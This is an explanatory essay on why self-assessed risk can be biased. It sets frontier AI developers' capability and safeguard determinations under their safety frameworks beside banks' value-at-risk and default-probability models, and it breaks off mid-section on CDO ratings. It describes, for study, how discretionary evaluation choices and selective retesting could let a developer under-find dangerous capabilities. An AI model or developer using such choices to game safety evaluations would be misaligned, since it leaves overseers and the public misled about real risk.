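# Industry conditions that make self-assessed risk unreliable, and how frontier AI developers fit them

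## Self-assessed risk and what frontier AI developers assess

In self-assessment of risk, a firm judges how dangerous its own product or activity is while also profiting from it. Banks do this when they use their own statistical models, known as internal models, to calculate how much capital they must hold against losses. Aircraft manufacturers do it when their own engineers check a design on a regulator's behalf. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, do it when they test a new model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and then decide whether to release it.

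Any such judgment can be wrong. Bias here means error in one direction, towards the answer that is least burdensome for the assessor.

### Why firms judge their own risks

Regulators and the public rely on firms to assess their own risks largely because the firms have the knowledge, data and access to the models. A developer's staff know how they trained a model and where earlier versions went wrong. They hold the training data and usage logs, and they can run a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, which outsiders can do only with the developer's permission.

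The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, gives similar reasons in a report on third-party assessment. Few outside organisations can test frontier models rigorously and securely, and few people combine AI skills with expertise in biology or cybersecurity. An outsider who wants to repeat a developer's test may need a near-identical version of the model and full documentation, including the exact prompts and scoring rules, and the Forum concedes that this is often difficult to arrange. It also recommends giving outsiders only the information they need, to protect training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

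The Forum represents the firms whose judgments are at issue, which is a reason for some caution, but the core of its account is hard to dispute. A developer knows its model better than anyone else does, but may know much less about pathogens or about how a military network is defended. The Forum itself says that developers may lack the data or expertise for highly specialised or classified areas. The relevant knowledge is therefore split, and nobody else can get the firm's part without its consent.

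### What the answer costs

Self-assessment becomes a problem when the result affects the firm's costs. A bank can hold less capital if its internal model produces a lower risk estimate. An AI developer that finds a model dangerous may have to build new protections, delay the release or stop training.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives some idea of how much extra computation and delay can follow when a developer rates a model's risk as high. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI decided that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the highest level of cyber capability it tracks. It extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with software tools, and estimated that such monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation monitored. Eleven days later, a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold until they could meet a stricter security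 standard. OpenAI also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, partly because of a security incident in July.

A simple example shows how such costs might affect a judgment. Suppose a developer puts the probability that a model has some dangerous ability at p. Safeguards cost C and, if the model has the ability, prevent an expected harm of H. For society as a whole, the safeguards are worth having when pH > C, or p > C/H. The developer pays all of C but would suffer only a share s of the harm, since most of the victims would be other people, so for the developer they are worth having only when p > C/(sH). With C = 1, H = 100 and s = 0.1, the cut-off is 1% for society and 10% for the developer. At a probability of 5%, the safeguards are worth having for society but not for the developer, even though nobody has misjudged the risk.

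A developer whose policy requires safeguards if a model has a certain ability cannot easily announce that the ability may well be there but that protection is not worth the money. To avoid the expense, it has to find that the ability is absent, so the pressure moves from the decision about safeguards to the judgment about the model. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has described this pressure in its own case. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that the company rewrote its policy in February 2026 partly because a finding that a model had reached a higher level would have triggered very costly protections or even a pause, which gave Anthropic an incentive not to make the finding. This account acknowledges the incentive but does not establish that any particular judgment was biased.

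Other incentives push the opposite way. A developer whose model caused a disaster could expect lawsuits, lost customers and harsher regulation, all of which raise s. Calling a model dangerous can also advertise its power. But safeguards have a certain and immediate cost, while a disaster may never happen, so the cost of safeguards probably weighs more in a decision about next month's release.

### Safety frameworks and their two decisions

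A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar policies. Outside reviewers rate these documents, and California and the European Union now attach legal duties to the assessments. OpenAI (2026) has addressed those duties in a separate governance framework.

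According to the Frontier Model Forum, most frameworks have two stages, and internal teams carry out both. The first leads to a capability determination, in which the developer decides whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards. The second leads to a safeguard determination, in which the developer decides whether its protections are good enough to train, use or release the model.

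Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks three areas in which AI could cause severe harm: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Each area has two thresholds. A model at the High level significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent, and OpenAI requires safeguards during its development as well. OpenAI's rule is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard.

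The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force from May 2025 to February 2026 linked the two decisions by allowing Anthropic to deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough below the thresholds, or if they had passed a threshold and the required safeguards were in place. Under the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic still makes both judgments, but they have fewer automatic consequences. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic no longer implies that it will pause if it cannot keep risks acceptable, and it now publishes an overall risk assessment every three to six months, with its reasons for going ahead.

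### One model from test to release

These rules leave the assessor discretion, meaning choices of method, threshold and interpretation. The extent of that discretion is easiest to see in a single case. The example here is a hypothetical developer with rules like OpenAI's and a new model, M, that is unusually good at biology. All the figures for M are invented.

The developer's discretion begins before M exists, when it chooses which dangers to track and where to set the thresholds (choice 1). Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, note that this planning stage determines which impacts get attention and how much risk is acceptable. For example, OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025 because it did not fit the criteria for inclusion, so the framework would not cover M's ability to persuade people. The biology threshold depends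 on what counts as "meaningful" help. M reaches the High level if it gives novices such help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021.

Once M is trained, the developer decides whether the framework covers it (choice 2). OpenAI's framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release, but it covers a minor update or a smaller model derived from a larger one only if that model's capabilities have risen unexpectedly. M is new, so it goes on to testing.

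The main test has 200 questions on fixing laboratory procedures that have gone wrong. The developer wrote the test and decided in advance that a score of 70% would be a sign that a model may have reached the threshold (choice 3). M's score depends partly on how hard the testers try (choice 4). OpenAI's policy is to test a version of the model that almost never refuses, using the highest settings and the best supporting software available, and to treat the result of any one attempt as a lower bound. M scores 64% on the first day and 72% after a week of work on prompts and tools, so a developer that stopped after the first day would have had a defensible score below 70%.

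Staff report the results, including the 72% score, to an internal committee, which at OpenAI is the Safety Advisory Group. The committee reaches its view by what OpenAI calls "holistic judgment" (choice 5). It might conclude that the score exaggerates the danger because the answers to a third of the questions are on the internet, or that it understates the danger because a real attacker would have months. Under OpenAI's rules, the committee may close the case if the score is below the mark, but it does not have to declare the threshold reached if the score is above it. It can also ask for deeper study, with or without outside testers (choice 6). M's committee orders a trial in which novices attempt the laboratory work. Those with M complete five of eight steps on average, compared with four for those without it, and the committee decides that M needs the stronger safeguards.

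In the second stage, the developer lists the ways M could cause severe harm, picks safeguards against each, and chooses how to measure the safeguards and what score counts as success (choice 7). It builds a filter for biology requests to M and sets a target that hired attackers should fail to extract a complete protocol in 100 hours. One attacker succeeds after 80 hours. Engineers close the gap, and the attackers find nothing in another 40 hours of trying.

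The committee has to decide whether M's filter meets OpenAI's standard that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm (choice 8). AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, objects that the phrase would suit any level of danger. This is a fair criticism of the wording. OpenAI does give examples of safeguards and ways to test them, but it calls them illustrative rather than definitive.

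The committee may also take account of what rivals have released (choice 9). OpenAI's framework has a competitor clause, which lets it relax its safeguards if a rival has released a comparable model with weaker ones. OpenAI may use the clause only if it has rigorously confirmed the rival's release, judges that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk (another self-assessment), publicly acknowledges the change, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

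Finally, OpenAI's committee only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the release decision and accepts whatever risk remains (choice 10). The company's leadership appoints the committee's members for one-year terms and can decide without them, although the board of directors can reverse the decision. M's chief executive approves the release.

None of these ten choices is improper. The tests are too crude for a mechanical rule, and a developer that treated 70% as the exact boundary of danger would often be wrong, in both directions. Discretion also allows a committee to be more careful than a score requires. But ten choices can each lean slightly the same way, each for a respectable reason, and together change the outcome substantially.

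According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company evaluates both a model and its safeguards during research, when its own employees use the model, and at release, and the model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. OpenAI also wants to build safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use, but The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes the company as calling these an aspiration, and hard to make as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (1 December 2026) covers the company's latest proposal, for common standards under which firms would prove that they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set capability limit. OpenAI left open who would enforce the limits.

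### Ruled out, reached, or treated as reached

M's committee asked for stronger safeguards on ambiguous evidence, and there is more than one finding that it could have put on record.

It could have ruled the capability out by claiming that M lacks it. This claim is the hardest to support, because a model may have an ability that testers failed to draw out. Anthropic (2026) ruled out one of its thresholds for automated AI research when it assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in February, but added that confident answers were becoming harder to reach and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

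A developer can declare that a model has reached a threshold, which is a positive claim that the model has the ability. Or it can make a precautionary classification, which means treating the model as having crossed the threshold because the developer cannot rule it out. OpenAI moved from the second to the first with Astra in 25 days. On 7 August, it wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it tightened its controls. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that this assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical. On 1 September, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it had gathered more evidence and now believed Astra met the threshold.

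Uncertainty costs a developer money if it applies safeguards unless it can rule a capability out, but saves it money if it waits until someone has demonstrated the capability. A developer that waits therefore has less reason to look hard. Precaution has its own drawbacks as evidence, because it costs little once the safeguards exist and leaves open whether the model has the capability, so nobody can later check whether the developer's judgment was right.

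A developer has less room to suspend judgment about whether its safeguards are sufficient, at least at release. If it follows its framework and ships a model past a threshold, it must conclude that they are. OpenAI took that position on Astra. Financial Express' *OpenAI’s Astra crosses a critical cybersecurity threshold. Here’s why it matters* reports that the company believed its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm for release.

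### Four conditions that may let bias persist

An incentive can push a firm's errors in one direction. Whether anyone notices and corrects those errors depends on the conditions under which the firm judges risk, and four conditions seem especially likely to matter.

- The assessment rests on models or methods so complex that outsiders cannot check them. A choice that favours the firm then looks like any other technical choice, and people without the firm's knowledge have no good way to challenge it.
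- The disasters in question are rare, so experience gives the assessor little feedback. A firm that puts a risk at one in 100,000 when it is really one in 100 will probably see several uneventful years either way, and may take them as proof that it was right.
- Competitors gain when the firm stops or slows down. Their presence raises the price of an unwelcome finding, and over time business may move towards whichever firm judges its own products most leniently.
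- External measurement is weak, meaning that nobody whom the firm neither controls nor can dismiss measures the same risk. Without a second figure to set beside the firm's own, even a large and consistent lean may stay invisible. This can happen with simple products as well as complex ones, if no outsider has the authority or the money to measure them.

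## How bias in a risk assessment is told apart from honest error

A risk estimate that turns out too low is weak evidence of bias, because honest people underestimate risks all the time. A regulator who took every underestimate as a sign of self-interest would accuse many firms that had only been unlucky or used a poor method. To see what better evidence would look like, it helps to split a reported figure into parts:

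reported risk = true risk + honest error + incentive term

In the simplest case, honest error is random, with estimates too high one year and too low the next. It can also lean one way, for instance if a whole industry relies on data from an unusually calm decade. The error is honest if the firm would have made it even with no stake in the answer. What matters for bias is the incentive term, the part of the error that depends on the assessor's stake in the answer.

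Suppose a firm reports a risk of 80 when the true figure is 100. The total error is −20, but the part caused by the firm's incentives could be −20, zero, or even +10 alongside an honest error of −30. Nobody can tell which from a single estimate, but comparing estimates made under different incentives helps. If similar firms with similar methods underestimate risk by more when a low answer is worth more to them, honest error is a poor explanation, because there is no reason for it to vary with the value of the answer.

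### Value-at-risk and the breach count

Bank trading is a good place to look for this pattern, because banks calculate a risk figure every day that can be checked against the next day's result. The figure, called value-at-risk, is the loss that a trading portfolio should exceed on only a small, stated share of days. A bank with a one-day value-at-risk of $23 million at the 99% level expects to lose more than $23 million on one trading day in 100. Each such day is called a breach. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so an accurate 99% figure should produce 63 × 0.01 = 0.63 breaches a quarter, or about five every two years.

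The expected number of breaches doesn't depend on how much risk a bank takes. A bank that doubles all its positions should report twice the value-at-risk, and its losses should still exceed the new figure on 1% of days. The breach count therefore measures how accurately the bank reported its risk.

Regulators use value-at-risk to set the capital a bank must hold against trading losses, which gives banks an incentive to understate it. Under the rules of the 2000s, most banks had to hold about three times the ten-day figure, which they usually calculated by multiplying the one-day figure by √10. Take a portfolio whose daily gains and losses follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation (a measure of their typical size) of $10 million. Its one-day 99% value-at-risk is 2.33 × 10 = $23.3 million, and the capital requirement is about $221 million. If the bank's staff assume a standard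 deviation of $8 million instead, the requirement falls to about $177 million. The effect of the lower estimate shows up only later, as losses exceed the reported figure on about 3% of days, or roughly two breaches a quarter.

A bank can get from 10 to 8 without inventing data. Banks typically estimate volatility from the past one to three years of prices, and a bank can defend choosing the calmer stretch.

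### Sixteen banks over twelve years

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, used breach counts to examine whether banks' errors followed their incentives. They searched the published accounts of large banks in the United States, Canada and Europe and found usable figures for 16 commercial banks, giving 497 quarterly observations between 2002 and 2013. The banks averaged 0.54 breaches per quarter, against an expected 0.63, so on average their models were accurate and if anything slightly cautious.

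But the average combined two opposite errors. Banks had 0.09 breaches a quarter in 2002–2006 and 0.15 in 2010–2013, so in calm years they reported far more risk than they turned out to face. During the financial crisis of 2007–2009, they had 1.52 a quarter, about 2.4 times the expected number. A regulator who checked only the twelve-year average would have found nothing wrong, even though the risk figures were least reliable when banks were closest to failing.

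The crisis figure is not proof of bias either. Markets suddenly became much more volatile, and a model fitted to calm years would have failed even at a bank with no interest in the answer. Begley and colleagues therefore needed to separate the quality of a bank's model from the effect of its incentives, and they wrote the relationship in much the same form as the decomposition above:

breaches next quarter = model quality + effect of incentives + noise

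Their main measure of incentive was equity, the owners' stake in the bank, as a share of its assets. A bank that is short of equity finds it expensive to raise more, so a lower capital requirement is worth more to it. They compared each bank with its own average, which removes lasting differences in skill, and with other banks in the same quarter, which removes shocks that hit them all. They also adjusted for size, profits and market volatility. A fall of one standard deviation in equity (on a logarithmic scale) was followed by 1.17 extra breaches in the next quarter, more than twice the overall average.

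One standard deviation is a large fall here because it reflects differences between banks as well as changes within them. For a bank with the average equity of 6.3% of assets, it means a drop to about 3.9%. Begley and colleagues estimate, assuming normally distributed returns, that a bank understated its value-at-risk by about 20% after such a drop. Their average bank needed $1.67 billion of capital against trading losses in 2008, so an understatement of that size would lower its requirement by around $330 million.

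The effect was also larger where the incentive was stronger. It was concentrated in banks whose trading was large relative to their equity, and was almost twice as large after a bank's shares had fallen by 5% or more in a quarter, when raising money from shareholders is harder. In the quarter after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, the same fall in equity was associated with 4.35 extra breaches. Any one of these results could have another cause, but honest error would have to explain all of them.

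### A jump in the penalty

It is harder to rule out that a bank's model got worse just as its equity fell. For example, a bank that had misunderstood mortgage securities might have lost money on them and kept underestimating their risk. Comparing banks within the same quarter does not remove this problem, because the shock would have hit some banks more than others.

To get around it, Begley and colleagues used a feature of the capital rules. Regulators count a bank's breaches over the past year and put it in one of three zones. A bank with up to four breaches is in the green zone, where the multiplier on its value-at-risk is 3. A fifth breach puts it in the yellow zone, where the multiplier rises to 3.4. This raises the capital it must hold by about 13%, and the bank also has to justify its model to the regulator. Further breaches raise the multiplier in smaller steps, up to 4 in the red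 zone, which starts at ten breaches.

A bank with three breaches in the past three quarters can expect to finish the year with about four and stay in the green zone, so it has a good reason to report cautiously. A bank with four can expect to finish in the yellow zone anyway. It already faces much of the extra scrutiny, so it has less to lose from another breach and can still save capital by reporting a low risk figure. Model quality may well differ between banks with few breaches and banks with many, but there is no obvious reason for it to change abruptly between three and four.

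Banks below the boundary averaged 0.28 breaches in the next quarter, and banks above it averaged 2.38. Among banks close to the boundary, the averages were 0.50 and 2.48. As a check, Begley and colleagues moved the boundary to other points and found no meaningful effect there.

The raw gap is probably larger than the effect of the incentive, because banks with several recent breaches are more likely to be in a crisis. Controlling for differences between banks and between quarters shrinks the gap from 2.1 breaches to about 1.2. The comparison also rests on only 24 bank-quarters in the yellow group, against 392 in the green group.

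When Begley and colleagues left out the crisis and made the full set of comparisons, the effect of equity was indistinguishable from zero, so their evidence is mostly about 2007–2009, when capital was scarce and volatility was high. To test whether outdated models explained the effect, they dropped 2007 altogether and, in a separate test, adjusted for each bank's breaches in the previous quarter. The effect remained in both tests. They also found that reported value-at-risk responded less to past market volatility when a bank had little equity. This suggests that such banks used their discretion over volatility estimates, though the result is statistically weaker.

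The case that banks' errors followed their incentives during the crisis is fairly strong. But the same banks overstated risk in calm years, so they don't seem to understate it all the time. Incentives may explain the overstatement too, since a bank with plenty of capital has more to fear from regulators' attention than from a somewhat higher capital requirement.

### How often a backtest catches a bad model

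Regulators compare value-at-risk with later losses, a procedure called backtesting, and base the zones on the results. But even with a new result every trading day, a year of data separates good models from bad ones less well than one might expect.

The Basel Committee, the international body of supervisors that drew up the zones, sets out the probabilities in its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). If breaches occur independently with probability p on each of 250 trading days, the chance of exactly k breaches is C(250, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(250, k) is the number of ways of choosing k days out of 250. The chance that a bank leaves the green zone is the sum of these terms from k = 5 upward. The second column below converts each breach rate into an understatement of value-at-risk, assuming normally distributed returns.

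| True breach rate | Understatement of value-at-risk | Chance of five or more breaches in a year | Chance of ten or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 10.8% | under 0.1% |
| 2% | 12% | 56.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 19% | 87.2% | 22.1% |
| 4% | 25% | 97.3% | 54.5% |

An accurate model leaves the green zone by chance in about 11% of years. A model with twice the permitted breach rate leaves it in only 56% of years, so a bank could understate its risk by 12% and go unnoticed in the other 44%. The Committee points out that no cut-off gives both a low chance of rejecting an accurate model and a low chance of accepting every relevant kind of inaccurate one, so it chose three zones rather than a single pass mark.

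The banks that Begley and colleagues studied seem to have understated their risk mainly at particular times, which is even harder to catch. If a bank's true breach rate is 3% in one quarter and 1% in the other three, it can expect about 3.8 breaches over the year and has only about a one in three chance of reaching five.

A bank that leaves the green zone may still be honest. If one bank in ten has a true breach rate of 2% and the rest have accurate models, more than 60% of the banks with five or more breaches in a given year will have had accurate models and bad luck. The Committee lists other innocent explanations, including a sudden rise in volatility, losses from trading during the day, and a programmer dividing by 250 instead of 225. It expects a bank in the yellow zone to show that its model is sound. That is a sensible rule for protecting depositors, but a bank's failure to satisfy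 it shows only that the model may be poor, not whether the bank's incentives played a part.

More data would help if the model stays equally inaccurate throughout. Over four years, a bank can collect 1,000 daily results. An accurate model has about an 8% chance of producing 15 or more breaches in that many results, while a model with a true breach rate of 2% has about a 90% chance. The same test for rare disasters would take far more trials than any firm will see.

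### Lying and motivated reasoning

An incentive can lower a reported risk in two ways. An assessor may believe one figure and deliberately report a smaller one. Or wanting a low figure may affect how the assessor looks for and weighs evidence, so that they come to believe the low figure they report, which psychologists call motivated reasoning.

Much of the evidence for motivated reasoning comes from disputes in which two sides see the same facts. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments in which each side's view of a fair settlement favoured itself. In such studies, people playing the plaintiff in a lawsuit tend to expect a higher award than people playing the defendant, although both have read the same case. Babcock and Loewenstein attributed the bias to selective evaluation of information and found that it caused negotiations to fail. A field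 study they reviewed found a similar bias among real negotiators for Pennsylvania teachers' unions and school boards.

These people's bias seems to be more than posturing, since it can work against their own interests. In bargaining experiments reported in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992), larger biases predicted longer strikes, which cost both parties money. A more direct test gives people a reason to be accurate in private. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) found that affiliation with an interested party swayed people's private judgments as well as their public statements, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. It concluded that the participants believed their own biased assessments.

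Professional training does not seem to be a reliable protection against bias. After a series of American accounting scandals, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argued in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that professionals are often unaware of how far conflicts of interest have compromised them, a gradual process they called "moral seduction". According to a summary by Management And Accounting Web, Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore add in an article on auditing that people cannot control such biases even when they try, and that very little ambiguity is enough to produce them. A bank's risk department is very different from a bargaining experiment, and none of this work measures how large the effect would be there, but risk assessors usually have plenty of ambiguity to work with.

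Honest steps can add up to a biased result. Suppose each run of a test for a dangerous ability has a 50% chance of scoring above the threshold. A team accepts a low result at once, but after a high result it repeats the test to rule out a mistake and reports the second run. It will report a low result 75% of the time, or 87.5% if it repeats the test once more after a second high result. Each run is a fair test, and checking a surprising result is good practice, but checking only the unwelcome results turns random error into error in one direction.

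This is why sincerity is no defence against motivated reasoning. If the members of such a team say they reported exactly what they found, they are telling the truth. Their honesty rules out deliberate understatement, but an outsider cannot learn from it how they came to their belief. They would probably pass any investigation that looked for lies, and they might be more persuasive than a liar because they have no doubts to hide.

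The two kinds of bias also call for different remedies. Penalties for false statements can deter someone who knows a statement is false, but they have little effect on someone who believes it. For motivated reasoning, it is more useful to set the number of runs before seeing any results, or to give the judgment to someone who gains nothing from a low risk estimate.

Breach counts cannot show whether a bank understated its risk deliberately or sincerely. Begley and colleagues call the under-reporting they found strategic, and some of it may have been. But a risk manager at a bank short of capital could also have come to sincerely believe that the calmer stretch of data was more representative, and the breaches would look the same. To show deliberate understatement, an investigator would need evidence of what the staff believed, such as a second, higher estimate that the bank used for its own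 decisions. The distinction matters less to someone who relies on the reported figure, because the figure is too low either way.

### The data that a test for bias needs

Begley and colleagues could test for bias because they had hundreds of comparisons between a stated risk and a later loss, and because the banks differed in how much they stood to gain from a low figure. Without those differences, they could have shown that the models were wrong in 2007–2009 but not why. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be a long series of findings that models lacked some dangerous ability, together with reliable later evidence of whether they had it.

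Where outcomes are missing, an investigator can compare two assessors of the same risk. Subtracting one report from the other removes the true risk, which nobody has to know:

difference between reports = difference in honest errors + difference in incentive terms

A single disagreement between two assessors may come from honest error, but this becomes less likely if the one with more to gain consistently gives the lower risk figure across many shared cases. Researchers have compared two banks' estimates for the same borrower in this way. But subtracting one estimate from the other also removes any bias they share, so two firms that understate risk by the same amount would appear to agree.

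Bias can also be told apart from honest error by looking at reports near a point where incentives jump. This requires a rule that makes the consequences of an answer change sharply at some point while the underlying risk changes only gradually, as at the edge of the green zone. Sometimes the reported figures are enough by themselves. If a developer has to add expensive safeguards when a model scores 70% on a test, and its models' scores cluster at 68% and 69% with very few at 70% and 71%, something other than the models' ability is probably affecting the scores. But to see such a pattern, an investigator would need dozens of comparable scores near the threshold and would need to know about the runs that the developer did not report.

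## Complex models that outsiders cannot check

To find out whether a firm has skewed a risk estimate in its own favour, an outsider has to examine each modelling choice behind it and judge whether the firm had a good technical reason for it or only a financial one. The more time, data, expertise and access this takes, the more opaque the estimate is. Opacity and complexity often occur together, but not always. Weather models are extremely complex, yet anyone can compare a forecast with the next day's weather. An outsider has almost no way to check a loan officer's impression of a company's managers, even though it is simple.

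Complexity makes a risk model harder to check mainly by multiplying the modeller's choices. Suppose a model involves 20 choices, each between two defensible options, one that raises the final estimate by 2% and one that lowers it by 2%. A modeller with no stake in the answer would choose each way about half the time, and the effects would roughly cancel. One who always chose the lower option would end up with 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, of the neutral figure. A reviewer could spend a week getting one of these choices reversed and raise the estimate by only about 4%, leaving the other 19 unchanged.

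### Two estimates for one borrower

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, studied how German banks used this kind of freedom after capital rules changed in 2007. Under the old rules, a bank held a fixed amount of capital against an unsecured corporate loan, however risky the borrower. Under the new rules, it could use its own models instead, and the capital then depended heavily on its estimate of the borrower's probability of default, the chance that the borrower would fail to meet its debts within the next year. Many banks ended up with more than 100 models and thousands of parameters. Because the systems were expensive, only 45 of the 1,603 banks in the sample adopted the new approach, but they accounted for about half of the loans.

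Supervisors approved the 45 banks' models one loan portfolio at a time, over as long as five years, so for a while a bank had some loans under the new rules and some under the old. It reported a probability of default for both kinds, but the number affected its capital requirement only for loans under the new rules.

That let Behn and colleagues compare different banks' estimates of the same firm's probability of default. A firm has one probability of default across all its lenders, because loan contracts usually treat a default on one loan as a default on all of them. The comparison covered firms that had borrowed from at least two of these banks, where one bank had already moved its loan to the new rules and another was still waiting for approval. For the same firm in the same year, the estimates were 22–29% lower for loans whose required capital depended on them. At the median estimate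 of 0.38%, correcting a gap of that size would raise the required capital from €5.19 to about €6 for every €100 of unsecured lending.

In every year from 2008 to 2012, loans under the new rules defaulted more often than the banks had predicted. For loans under the old rules, the predictions were about right in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards. The recession is a poor explanation for the gap between the two groups, because it hit both and the gap lasted into the recovery. Behn and colleagues estimate that the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital if the rules had used actual default rates, which would have raised the requirement for the unsecured part of these loans by 76%.

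Most of the shortfall, €24.4 billion, came from the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates. Banks estimated an average probability of default of 0.06% for these loans, but the actual rate was 0.53%. In the quarter with the highest estimates, the actual rate was only 1.2 times the estimate. Under the capital formula, slightly lowering an estimate reduces required capital most for safe borrowers. Banks with less capital also reported lower probabilities of default for the same firm in the same year.

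The evidence on discretion itself is weaker. Some banks used a basic version of the new approach and estimated only the probability of default. Others used an advanced version and also estimated their losses if a borrower defaulted. On average, loans under the advanced version had lower capital requirements and higher losses, as one would expect if banks used the extra discretion in their own favour. But the difference tended to be statistically insignificant once Behn and colleagues controlled for the firm and the bank.

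### Bias without an adjustment

Behn and colleagues found that banks did not significantly change their risk estimates for existing borrowers when a portfolio moved to the new rules, although lowering them would have been the obvious way to save capital. The bias was in the estimates for new loans. Among loans under the new rules, banks underestimated actual defaults by more on those made in the 12 months after the reform than on those made in the 12 months before it. The difference was about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010. Loans under the old rules showed no such difference.

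Banks could understate risk without changing any number already on file. They needed permission to change an approved model, but their staff supplied its inputs, which included impressions of things like the quality of a firm's management as well as accounting data. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks had less reason to record a bad impression once doing so raised their capital requirements. If the modellers had fitted a model to years of frank notes, and loan officers then stopped writing down their doubts, the model would give a badly run firm the same probability of default as a well run one. An auditor looking for tampering would find nothing, because the model would be unchanged and everything in the file might be true.

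Competition between banks may have produced part of the bias without anyone intending it. When two banks compete for a borrower, the one with the more optimistic model can offer better terms and win the loan, so the estimates on record come disproportionately from models that were too optimistic about that particular firm. Behn and colleagues cannot rule this out, but they doubt that it explains all of the bias. Banks charged higher interest on loans under the new rules (8.8% on average, against 7.9%), even to the same firm in the same year, which suggests that someone at the bank knew about the risk. However, the researchers had to infer these rates from repayment patterns, and could do so for only a small part of the sample. The people who priced a loan may also have been different from those who filled in the risk model, so the higher rates do not show that anyone deliberately understated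 the risk.

The supervisors did not see interest rates, and they examined the models one at a time. If a portfolio of 1,000 firms had a reported probability of default of 1% and a true one of 1.3%, roughly the gap in Germany, the supervisor would expect 10 defaults a year and see about 13. But even if the 1% estimate were accurate, 13 or more firms would default in about one year in five if defaults were independent, and in a recession they are not. Behn and colleagues could see the pattern because they pooled tens of thousands of loans from 45 banks.

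### Borrowers that are harder to check

The German study shows that estimates were biased where banks gained from the bias, but opacity may have had little to do with it. A better test would hold the bank's incentive fixed and vary how much outsiders know about the borrower. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, came close to this by using large American loans shared by several banks. Each bank reports its own estimate of the same borrower's probability of default in the same quarter, so Plosser and Santos could measure how far each estimate was from the group's median.

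In the 2014 version of their study, Plosser and Santos had data from 15 banks. One bank's risk estimates averaged 25% below the median and another's 69% above it. Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk. A capital ratio one percentage point lower was associated with an estimate about 0.07 percentage points lower, compared with a median estimate of 0.70%. This link was significantly weaker for publicly traded borrowers, which publish accounts and usually have a credit rating, so banks short of capital lowered their estimates less when outsiders could check them. Honest disagreement, which is also more likely over private firms, would spread estimates in both directions rather than lower them at the banks with the least capital.

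Plosser and Santos still found a link between low capital and low risk estimates when they compared each bank with its own average over time, and the link was weaker for public firms. These findings count against the possibility that banks with little capital are more relaxed about risk, which would explain both the thin capital and the low estimates. They used other banks' estimates as their benchmark, so they can show which banks gave lower estimates but not which banks were right. They also found a larger effect for risky loans, whereas the German banks understated risk most on safe ones. Both teams explain their results by the shape of the same capital formula, which makes the explanation less convincing for each.

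*Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, by Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova, examines how banks build their models, which neither of those studies did. It covers models of value-at-risk, the trading-loss figure that regulators check by counting breaches. Using what 17 large banks disclosed about their models between 2002 and 2019, it looks at three choices that regulators leave open. A bank can simulate losses by replaying past price changes or by generating a wider range of random scenarios. It can use the minimum one year of past prices or a longer history. It can calculate ten-day losses directly or scale up a one-day figure.

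Banks that used random scenarios reported about 10% more risk, those that scaled up a one-day figure about 13% more, and those that used a longer history of data about 50% more. The 50% figure is the least reliable, because hardly any bank changed its practice during the period and the banks may have differed in other ways. Banks with little equity were about 30% less likely to make the conservative choices, and outside a crisis the less conservative choices rarely led to a penalty. Each of those less conservative choices is easy to defend. For example, replaying past prices is simpler than random simulation and requires no assumption about how losses are distributed.

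Where there were more supervisors per bank, the choices of banks with more equity and those with less differed less. This fits the idea that opacity makes banks' choices harder to check, since more staff can check more of them. In a later version of the study, Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova (2026) add that banks using the softer simulation method had higher actual market risk but reported less of it to the regulator.

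### A sound model and a hidden override

A firm can also run a reasonable model and then override its result. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, studied how one of the three big credit rating agencies rated 916 collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO is a pool of loans, bonds or other debts that the issuer divides into slices. The safest slice gets paid first, so losses reach it only after they have wiped out every slice below it. If the agency calculates with its model that a pool will almost certainly lose no more than 30%, up to 70% of the CDO can be rated AAA, the top rating.

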